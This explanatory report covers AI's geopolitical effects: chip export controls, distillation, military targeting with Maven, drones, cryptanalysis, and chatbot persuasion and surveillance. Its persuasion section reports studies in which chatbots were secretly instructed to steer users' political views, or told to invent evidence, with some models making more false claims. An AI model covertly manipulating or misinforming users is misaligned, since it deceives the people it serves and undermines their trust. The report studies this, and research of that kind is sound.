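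Trump's policy on chip sales to China has gone back and forth. In April 2025 his administration tightened controls on the H20, one of Nvidia's weaker chips for China. In December it decided to let approved Chinese customers buy the much stronger H200. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would refuse such sales and began to judge them case by case, according to a chronology on molodetz.nl. The head of BIS later pressed his staff to approve them faster, according to three people cited in The Information's article *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Yet in May BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they still needed licences to supply Chinese companies' operations abroad.

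Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the third quarter of 2026. On 17 November it told analysts it was no longer shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). A new rule that took effect two days later tightened licensing again, this time to restrict access to advanced computing overseas, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

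These reversals reflect a disagreement over selling chips to China. Supporters argue that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and deprive Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, of customers. Opponents think the computing power China would gain matters more. Three million H200s in one year would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Actual sales of $2.4 billion were far smaller, equal to 80,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each.

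### Whether the controls slowed Chinese developers

The controls have held back China's production of chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's total. The main bottleneck is memory. Huawei has relied on stockpiled and smuggled Korean parts, and if it could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. One of Huawei's big data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

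The effect of the controls on Chinese models is much less obvious, and they have not stopped China from building very good ones. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in Akimitsu's sample for 2025, and American organisations 68. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which rivals Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on important benchmarks, according to the German broadcaster DW. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim.

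This is partly because Chinese developers have found other ways to get compute. TechSpot reports that Alibaba and ByteDance moved some training to data centres in Singapore and Malaysia, where they rent chips from foreign owners. This arrangement was generally legal when Epoch AI studied smuggling in April 2026. There is also evidence of illegal trade, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

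Training one excellent model also takes far less compute than serving it to hundreds of millions of people while running thousands of experiments for the next one. A chip shortage might therefore affect how widely a country can use AI more than its models' benchmark scores, which matters a great deal if adoption decides economic strength. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, which fits this explanation, although low prices in China would have a similar effect. Export controls have probably limited the quantity of Chinese AI more than its quality, but nobody can observe how it would have developed without them.

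### China's answers

China has chokepoints of its own. It required licences for exports of gallium and germanium in 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in 2024. Gallium makes up so little of a chip's cost that even a large price rise would barely affect the final price. If it accounts for 0.1 per cent of the cost, a tenfold increase adds less than 1 per cent. But a manufacturer who cannot get any gallium cannot make the chip, so a cut-off is a much more serious threat than a higher price.

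Other countries could in principle replace this supply, because gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, which is common. China dominates production because it built the refineries. But its share was slightly higher in 2025 than in 2020, despite the two years of restrictions. Restrictions encourage other countries to develop alternatives, but this can take a long time, especially when investors fear that China will resume exports and undercut new producers.

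These minerals have become part of the bargaining over chips. China suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States, but only until late November 2026, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the latest American chip rule, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that American officials complained in September that China was delivering fewer rare earths than it had promised. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November but reached no new agreement on rare earths or technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

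China is also preparing to restrict its AI exports. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. The draft would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. Exporters must register in advance until the final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The exemptions suggest that China wants to keep some technology at home without losing the foreign users its open models have won.

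### How capability gets past chip controls

Open-weight models are the simplest route. A developer anywhere can download one, study it and train it further without going through customs. At first this mostly helped Chinese developers who built on American models, but American developers now build on Chinese models too. In July 2026 Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 per cent of activity on OpenRouter, and models from American developers for 33 per cent. OpenRouter is only one platform, and its users probably favour cheap open models more than most businesses do. A downloaded model also needs chips to run, so a government that wants to offer one to its whole population still needs a lot of compute.

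Better algorithms can partly replace chips. According to Stanford HAI, the open model OLMo 3.1 Think matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with almost 90 times fewer parameters, largely because its developers chose their training data more carefully. If such improvements halved the compute needed for a given result each year, a developer with an eighth of the leader's compute could match today's best model in three years. But the leader can use the same improvements, so they help a follower reach a fixed level of capability without necessarily closing the gap.

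Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is the most disputed route. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to train one of Alibaba's models. OpenAI had paid for the computing used to train o1, and the researchers needed only its answers. This case comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records, which AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). An earlier Reuters review found that Chinese military researchers had trained defence systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

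American officials have objected to distillation more and more forcefully. In an April 2026 memo, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios described campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection, according to ASIS International, a security association. On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026).

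Companies worldwide use distillation, which is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when they met American officials in Chengdu in July. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no specific commitments. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that the American campaign extends an old story about Chinese theft and prepares the way for controls on models and algorithms.

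The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side is neutral. The Reuters records show that distillation is common, but not how much it improved any leading model.

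If distillation is Chinese developers' main shortcut, as the American view holds, their progress should slow sharply if American companies manage to block it. A Chinese model that beat the models it learned from across the board would also be hard to explain. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Distillation also can't fully replace chips, since the student model still needs computing power for training and use. It is probably an important shortcut for Chinese developers, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it is the main one.

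### What middle powers can gain from sovereign AI

AI sovereignty is the extent to which a country independently controls its AI technology. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, suggest measuring it as a fraction. If a country uses 100 units of compute and controls 20 of them itself, its sovereignty in compute is 0.2. They propose a similar fraction for frontier models. They compare AI to air power, where a country that buys foreign fighter jets can have a strong air force and still depend on the seller.

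No middle power can be completely independent, since even the United States needs TSMC and ASML. A more realistic aim is to supply something that others need and would find hard to replace, as the Netherlands does with lithography and South Korea does with memory. This gives a government bargaining power, but it doesn't guarantee control over the technology. The United States, for example, has already limited where ASML can sell.

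Open-weight models offer some independence at lower cost. A health ministry that runs one in its own data centre keeps patients' records in the country, and the developer cannot switch the model off. This matters because, as Segal points out, AI companies could cut weaker states off from models or compute in a dispute over taxes or content rules. But the ministry still needs foreign chips, and it depends on developers in China or the United States to publish better models.

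The United States wants these countries to use American AI instead. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a declaration under Pax Silica, an American initiative, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the American official who announced this, called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive". Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department official, expects calls for sovereignty to push much of the world towards Chinese open-weight models, at least at the margin. On that view, every sudden change in American export policy strengthens the case for using Chinese models.

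Building AI capacity at home is expensive and may bring only modest results. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have about 5 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2031, compared with 15 per cent for China and a little under 70 per cent for the United States. That share may be enough to run public services and much of industry, but it is less likely to be enough to compete at the frontier. Segal warns that countries that are behind may never catch up if AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly. Middle powers can still gain a lot by using AI well, as Singapore's high adoption rate suggests.

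## How AI becomes military strength

Armed forces use AI mainly to find and strike targets faster, to fly cheap drones in large numbers, and to attack or protect computer systems. The public record is fullest on targeting, because the United States relied heavily on AI when it and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The main American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, lasted 38 days and ended with a ceasefire in April, but the United States resumed bombing in July.

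### The kill chain, step by step

The US Air Force divides the kill chain into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (2026), the defence analyst John Arquilla argues that the Air Force wants AI mainly to complete these steps faster. The Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, now helps with all six. It grew out of Project Maven, the programme to analyse drone video. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, it had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and perhaps 80,000 a year later. The second figure relies on Palantir's claim that the number of users doubles every six months.

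Satellites and drones may well photograph a missile launcher parked under trees, but they take far more pictures than people can look at. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS, a Washington think tank, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Computer-vision models, trained on labelled pictures, search the images and draw a box around anything that looks like a launcher. An analyst then confirms or rejects each match.

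These models can do badly in unfamiliar places. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that some models succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan but only 30 per cent in the Philippines, where the background was green jungle instead of dusty ground. A correct detection can also lead to an attack on the wrong target. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor said that he and the two men who died were farm labourers on their way home (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*), but the US military rejected his claim.

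The next task is fusion, the engineers' term for combining evidence about the same object. Suppose one truck in 100 on this road is a launcher, so the odds are 1 to 99. A radio signal that launchers emit ten times as often as other trucks raises the odds to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9 per cent. A second clue of the same strength makes the odds roughly even, and a third raises the probability to about 91 per cent. Three weak clues make a fairly strong case, but only if they are independent. If two of them come from the same old database, software that counts them separately will put the probability far too high.

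Drew Cukor, Project Maven's first director, said analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time getting the data together and 3 per cent analysing it. In 2024 CENTCOM, the American military command for the Middle East, fed Maven data from 179 sources, including radar, satellites and intercepted communications. Maven puts it all on one map.

Commanders can then ask for a list of radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance, as Klare (2026) describes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven also suggests which aircraft or missile unit should attack, comparing distance, fuel and time to strike. The choice gets harder with several targets. Suppose one aircraft is 5 minutes from the launcher and 6 from a radar station, while another is 10 minutes from the launcher and 30 from the radar station. If the first aircraft goes to the launcher because it is closer,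 the second takes half an hour to reach the radar station. If the first goes to the radar station instead and the second to the launcher, both targets are hit within ten minutes.

People do the rest of the staff work. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, intelligence officers keep lists of places that nobody may strike, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of an attack. American policy still requires people to select the targets.

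After the strike, sensors scan the site again, and Maven can turn the damage reports into a new target list within minutes. The damage is easy to misjudge, because a photograph may show a hole in a factory roof but not whether workers had already moved the machinery out.

Large language models, which work with text, were a late addition to this system. They let officers ask questions in ordinary language and can look for patterns across thousands of detections over time. Anthropic's Claude has filled this role since late 2024, but the Pentagon is replacing it because of its dispute with the company. Accounts of Claude's importance differ. Klare describes the combined system as producing ranked target lists, whereas Defense One calls Claude a sophisticated interface to older tools that already fused data and assessed damage.

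An official at the American satellite intelligence agency told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, relays the figures as a rise from under 100 targets a day to 1,000, and then to 5,000.

### What the output figures measure

In Scarlet Dragon, a series of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. Analysts regard the 2003 cell as the most efficient in American history. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) first reported the comparison. But nobody was shooting at the 20 people or jamming their communications. The count also leaves out everyone elsewhere who makes the system work, such as the people who label training pictures, of which one model can need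 10,000.

In the war, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets hit in 38 days. WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours* and successive editions of CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) give official totals for the period in between, which show the rough pace of the strikes.

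| Period | Total targets by the end | Average per day in the period |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Day 2 | 1,250 | 250 |
| Days 3–13 | 6,000 | about 430 |
| Days 14–29 | 11,000 | about 310 |
| Days 30–38 | 13,000 | about 220 |

The general decline is probably real, although the dip on day two may only reflect rounding in the totals. The decline suggests that planners had prepared many of the opening day's targets before the war, and that software did not limit the campaign afterwards. If Maven could really process 5,000 targets a day, the armed forces used about 7 per cent of that capacity on average. CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, reported over 13,500 strikes and more than 10,200 sorties (flights by single aircraft), according to Breaking Defense (2026). At that ratio, hitting 5,000 targets a day would take nearly 3,800 daily sorties, compared with an actual average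 of about 270.

Speed matters most when a target may soon disappear. Of the 13,000 targets, 4,000 were dynamic, meaning they appeared when aircraft were already in the air. Staff could have planned many of the other 9,000 in advance, more slowly and with more people.

AI also protected American crews. An Air Force general credited it with cutting the time threat warnings took to reach the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second covers 300 kilometres in 20 minutes, so a warning delayed that long could easily arrive after the crew had flown past the danger.

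AI's contribution is hard to separate from that of the aircraft, the bombs and months of planning. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) points out that nobody outside the military knows exactly how or how much it used Maven and other AI tools.

### Whether more strikes brought success

The American military says it won. On 8 April the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the United States had achieved every objective, and General Dan Caine said its forces had sunk more than 90 per cent of Iran's regular fleet, destroyed about 80 per cent of its air defences and attacked about 90 per cent of its weapons factories. Hegseth expected Iran to need decades to rebuild, according to the Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready*. In May Cooper told senators that Iran could no longer fire missiles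 on its earlier scale and could not replace them for years. He said the goal was to degrade Iran's missiles, drones and navy, along with the industries behind them. The campaign may well have met that goal, since degrading them only requires damaging them.

Other evidence suggests that much of the damage was temporary or smaller than the military believed. American intelligence agencies thought Iran had kept about 70 per cent of its missiles and a similar share of its mobile launchers, according to a New York Times report relayed by Army Times (2026). *Intel Suggests Iran's Missiles Aren't Gone* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that the agencies also found Iran had rebuilt 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil normally passes. Cooper said the published numbers were wrong. In October Western officials told Bloomberg that Iran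 could still make missiles quickly and was also getting some from Russia. The White House rejected this too, according to *Iran rebuilds missile and drone factories, replenishes arsenal despite US-Israeli strikes* (Ben Ari, 2026).

These officials were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check either side's count, but Cooper's own advice in July points in the same direction. Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026) reports that after two weeks of renewed bombing around the strait, he recommended stopping because the strikes had reached the limit of their effectiveness and the designated targets were mostly exhausted. Faster targeting is of little use when few targets remain. Cooper thought the strikes had seriously reduced Iran's ability to attack ships, and suggested that a return to full-scale war could finish the fifth of the original targets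 that American forces had not yet hit.

The strait also shows that destroying most of an enemy's weapons may not be enough. Cooper said American forces had eliminated about 90 per cent of Iran's more than 8,000 naval mines. That leaves around 800, and a handful may be enough to keep insurers and shipowners away. On 3 December Iran was still claiming that tankers had struck mines there, while an American blockade had turned back 163 vessels, according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*.

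Arquilla thinks the failure was predictable, because bombing an enemy's homeland has rarely won a war by itself and AI does not change this. American bombing flattened North Korean cities, but that war ended in a draw. The United States dropped more bombs on North Vietnam than fell on Nazi Germany and still lost. In Afghanistan in 2001, the Taliban held out for weeks, until American aircraft began supporting local fighters on the ground. Air Force generals told Arquilla they hoped AI would finally make strategic bombing work, and he considers Iran the latest evidence that it won't.

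His examples support the claim about air power better than the claim about AI. Bombing failed in Korea and Vietnam without AI, so its failure in Iran does not show that AI made anything worse. AI may have helped the United States destroy more than it otherwise would have, but it did not remove the old difficulties. Iran scatters its factories, puts missiles in tunnels where cameras cannot see them, and can repair damage. A president also cannot learn from a ranking of targets how much damage would make Iran's leaders give in, or whether any amount would.

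Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat, similarly argues in O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Targets hit are easy to count and announce, which probably makes the mistake more tempting.

### Cheap drones in large numbers

Ukraine has used AI differently. Its forces still need to find targets in large numbers of images, and a deputy defence minister said in 2025 that AI analysed more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month. But small, cheap drones carry out many of the strikes, and Arquilla considers using them to support troops and ships far more promising than using AI for strategic bombing.

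A typical attack drone sends video to its operator by radio and receives steering commands in return. A jammer drowns out those commands by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. A radio signal in open air weakens with the square of the distance it travels, so a jammer close to the drone can overpower a distant operator. If the operator's transmitter is 8 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 200 metres from it, the jammer is 40 times closer and its signal is 1,600 times stronger when it reaches the drone. The link therefore tends to fail just as the drone approaches its target.

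Onboard guidance avoids this problem. While the link still works, the operator marks a vehicle on the video. A small computer on the drone then finds the vehicle in each new picture and steers to keep it in the centre. At 25 metres a second, the last 500 metres take 20 seconds, during which the drone no longer needs the radio. Guidance does not protect the drone from nets or guns, and a good decoy may still fool it. Some drones avoid jamming without AI by trailing a fibre-optic cable.

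The savings can be large even if the guidance is imperfect. If a drone costs $500 and one in five hits a target, each hit costs $2,500. Adding a $100 computer that doubles the success rate would lower that to $1,500. The computer also reduces the number of operators needed, which matters because Ukraine has thousands more drones than trained people to fly them. One operator can now oversee several drones on their way to the front and pick their targets, and the software flies the final attack.

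In this arrangement a person has approved a particular target, even though nobody can call the drone back in the last few seconds. Drones can also search for their own targets, but some makers leave that choice to a person for practical reasons. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed vehicles, so software that recognises a tank may not distinguish one side's tanks from the other's, and soldiers are unlikely to trust a weapon that might attack their own side. Maven's models struggled in Ukraine with snow and with tanks that had lost their turrets. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

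Jamming, however, gives armies a reason to let drones decide more on their own, because a drone that needs a person's approval is useless if its request cannot get through. Arquilla expects future drones to attack in coordinated swarms without any link to a controller. He credits AI drones with helping Ukraine slow a much larger Russian force to a daily advance shorter than that of the British at the Somme in 1916. Minefields, artillery and trenches surely helped too, so it is hard to say how much AI contributed.

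### Cyber operations and code-breaking

An intruder who breaks into a military network can read plans, corrupt data or shut down equipment without firing a weapon. Such an attack generally requires finding a software flaw, using it to get in, and staying unnoticed long enough to act. Finding flaws used to take scarce experts a lot of time, and AI is reducing the expert time needed.

The clearest public examples come from cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that one of its models, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures designed to withstand quantum computers. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack. The model took 60 hours to find it, at a cost of about $100,000.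 HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the attacker's work, so going from 128 bits to 64, for example, would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. Someone who can forge a digital signature might be able to send a false order or pass off malicious software as an official update.

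In November Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an older system that relies on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its prime factors. According to Digg's summary, one is a way round older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring keys in bulk.

Neither discovery would let a rival read a modern army's communications. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and security experts have advised against 1024-bit RSA for years. But older systems and messages may be vulnerable, because armed forces keep equipment for decades and a rival may have stored intercepted messages that it could not read at the time. A government that made a similar discovery about a current system would also have strong reason to keep it secret, so published cases probably understate what intelligence agencies can do.

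Defenders can use the same models to search their own software first. They have access to the original code, and one repair can protect every user who installs it. But an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, and while a phone may install an update overnight, a warship's control system could wait years for one. According to Arquilla, all the American armed services now agree that AI should be free to defend networks, because hackers use AI too. A cyberattack, like missiles approaching a ship, may move too fast for a person to approve each response.

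### What is known about China

China's government has made military AI a priority. Its 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as approaching, and Chinese military researchers have trained defence systems on outputs from American models. China also makes most of the world's small commercial drones. In a war that uses up thousands of drones, that production capacity could matter more than having the best language model.

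It is unclear how well China's military AI would work in a war. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has no record comparable to America's in Iran or Ukraine's against Russia. Research papers and military parades show what its armed forces want, but they are weak evidence of what a Chinese commander could do in combat. The American experience suggests some caution about both sides' claims. Outsiders cannot agree on how many missiles Iran has left after 13,000 strikes, so they are unlikely to know how an untested Chinese system would perform.

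### Attack or defence, large states or small

Strategists say that a technology favours attack if it makes taking or destroying something cheaper relative to protecting it. AI does this in some settings and the reverse in others. It makes fixed, visible targets such as radar stations, ships in port and above-ground factories easier to destroy. It also makes troops easier to spot when they move in the open, which an attacking army usually has to do. In the land war in Ukraine, this seems to have helped the defender.

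Cheap drones can also exhaust a defence. If a drone costs $50,000 and the missile that stops it costs $1 million, stopping $10 million of drones takes $200 million of missiles. In July General Caine warned privately that a shortage of interceptors could hamper the protection of American forces and allies. AI may eventually help defenders, for example by guiding cheap drones that ram attacking ones, but the attacker has the advantage until defenders have enough of them.

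Overall, AI seems to favour forces that can stay hidden over those that have to gather in the open. That makes conquest harder, but it also makes it easier to do damage from a distance. In cyber operations, the advantage probably depends on how quickly defenders repair their systems, so the same tool could favour the attacker when the target is an old power station and the defender when it is a well-run cloud company.

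Large states still gain the most from a system like Maven because it needs satellites, aircraft, secure networks and weapons that can reach the target, and most countries have few of these. A small state can buy part of the package. NATO acquired a version of Maven from Palantir in 2025, and CENTCOM has announced a joint AI task force with the United Arab Emirates. But a buyer depends on the supplier for updates and perhaps for much of the intelligence.

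Smaller states benefit more from drones, because they can build them from commercial parts and adapt them within weeks. Ukraine has used them to hold off a much larger army, and Iran has obstructed a vital waterway with drones, missiles and mines, many of which need no AI. Neither comes close to the American ability to strike thousands of targets far from home. The gap between what large and small states can destroy may therefore grow, even as it becomes more expensive for large states to get what they want by force.

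## How AI becomes political power

Governments get most of what they want without using force. Many people agree with them, others expect to be punished if they disobey, and soldiers and officials carry out orders because that is their job. AI could affect all three. A government can use a chatbot to argue with millions of people at once, and police can use facial-recognition software to identify who attended a protest. More capable systems might one day do the work of the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a ruler now needs.

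### How well chatbots persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used three experiments with 76,977 UK adults to test how far a short conversation with AI can change political opinions. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, and most then discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for one side. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, participants moved an average of 9.4 points towards the model's side, and those who had disagreed at the start moved 15.2 points.

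Giving the models personal information to tailor their arguments to each person added less than half a point to their effect, although such tailoring is a common fear about AI. Facts, or at least statements that sounded like facts, worked better. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be persuasive. The instruction to use facts also made some models less accurate. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o got 62 per cent of its claims right under that instruction and 78 per cent under others. The errors don't seem to have persuaded people, though, because telling a model to invent evidence did not increase its effect.

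The leading AI companies may not be the only ones with this ability. The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times as much compute would add only about 1.6 points. They got a larger gain from a cheaper technique, in which a small open-weight model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and a second model chose the one it predicted would persuade best. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, which at least matched a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A minor party or a poor country could perhaps do the same, and controls on advanced chips would do little to stop it. But the second model was itself a version of GPT-4o, so the experiment still depended on a leading company.

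Chatbots can now be more persuasive than skilled people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, yet the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further. A debater typically took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Its advantage may come mostly from how many claims it can fit into a conversation.

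Campaigns also need people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, invited nearly 15,000 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The fact-heavy approach changed opinions the most but produced the fewest extra signatures. AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. AI may therefore help a party to mobilise its own supporters, although signing a petition online takes much less effort than voting.

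These effects fade. In the 2025 experiments, about 40 per cent of the shift remained after a month. Five to ten months after the tests with debaters, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### From experiments to elections

All these researchers paid people to talk to a chatbot about politics, which few people do by choice. According to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting in the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the US congressional midterm elections. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) cite this figure in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* to explain their own result.

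Researchers tested what happens when a chatbot has to bring up politics itself. For eight weeks, 3,160 American voters used a purpose-built chatbot for whatever they liked. For some, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The rest used an ordinary version, and some of that group then had one openly persuasive conversation.

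Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote among participants on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points. The covert persuasion would have shifted it by one point, which is small enough to be chance.

Four in ten people in the covert group never saw the subject mentioned. The others saw a median of 54 words about it per relevant conversation, compared with 212 in the open group. Yet the covert group rated the chatbot as more biased and was less keen to keep using it. A company that quietly tilted its chatbot would therefore gain little and might lose customers. Training the model to persuade, instead of just changing its instructions, might work better, but Velez and colleagues did not test this.

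A rough estimate of what such conversations could do to an election multiplies three numbers:

change in vote share ≈ share of voters reached × shift per person reached × fraction of the shift that lasts

Suppose 2 per cent of voters talk to an openly persuasive chatbot a month before an election, the conversation moves their votes by 21 percentage points, and 40 per cent of that shift lasts until election day. The result would change by 0.02 × 21 × 0.4, or about 0.17 percentage points, which could decide a very close election. But people probably change their vote less readily than their view of an unfamiliar policy, and the other side can use chatbots too.

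American campaigns have also used AI to make advertisements. According to Velez and colleagues, campaign ads usually have a small effect on opinions of a candidate, about the same as their eight weeks of covert persuasion had. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with an AI was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a text it had written. Ads are also one-way messages, so campaigns may get more out of using AI to talk to voters. The researchers who tested the debaters mention reports that some campaigns already use AI to hold text conversations with voters.

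Foreign influence campaigns also use chatbots. In August 2024 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to write articles and social media comments, some about the American presidential election. Most of the social media posts that OpenAI identified got few or no likes, shares or comments. This low engagement is weak evidence about later operations, which have had better models.

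People seem to find a model equally persuasive whichever country they think it comes from, according to *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), so a foreign chatbot may be able to influence people even if they know its origin. This matters while American and Chinese companies compete to supply the rest of the world with chatbots. However, participants changed their views more slowly on political subjects than on others, and an eight-week experiment can't show how years of relying on a foreign chatbot would affect which issues people think are important.

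### Surveillance and the firms that supply it

A government that fails to persuade people can still make it riskier for them to organise by monitoring what they say. Monitoring a whole population used to take a huge number of officials. If 10 million people each send 50 messages a day and an official can read 500, reading everything takes a million officials. If software picks out one message in 10,000, a hundred officials can read all the messages it selects, though it will miss some dissidents and flag many harmless people.

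Some of the best evidence on whether AI helps a government keep control comes from China. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, matched records of local unrest with government purchases of facial-recognition software. Their data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly three million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog. After unrest, local police bought more of the software, mostly in the following quarter, and more of the high-resolution cameras that supply its images.

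The timing alone doesn't prove that unrest caused the purchases, because a booming city might have both more protests and more money for software. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather in the street but presumably doesn't otherwise affect what software the police buy. When they looked only at the unrest that local weather would predict, they found a similar increase in purchases.

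Measuring whether the software reduces unrest is harder still, because the police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as though cameras cause protests. Beraja and colleagues instead compared how much unrest the same kind of weather produced in different places. Weather that favours protest had a smaller effect where the police had already bought more AI. AI bought by other government departments made no such difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or more modern cities being calmer.

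The suppliers also gained. Within two years of its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a firm was producing about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6 per cent. Some of these were for commercial customers, and the firm became three times as likely to start exporting. Government data may be part of the reason, because a firm can use what it learns from police cameras to improve products for other buyers. Repression at home can therefore help an industry compete abroad and improve the tools that other governments buy.

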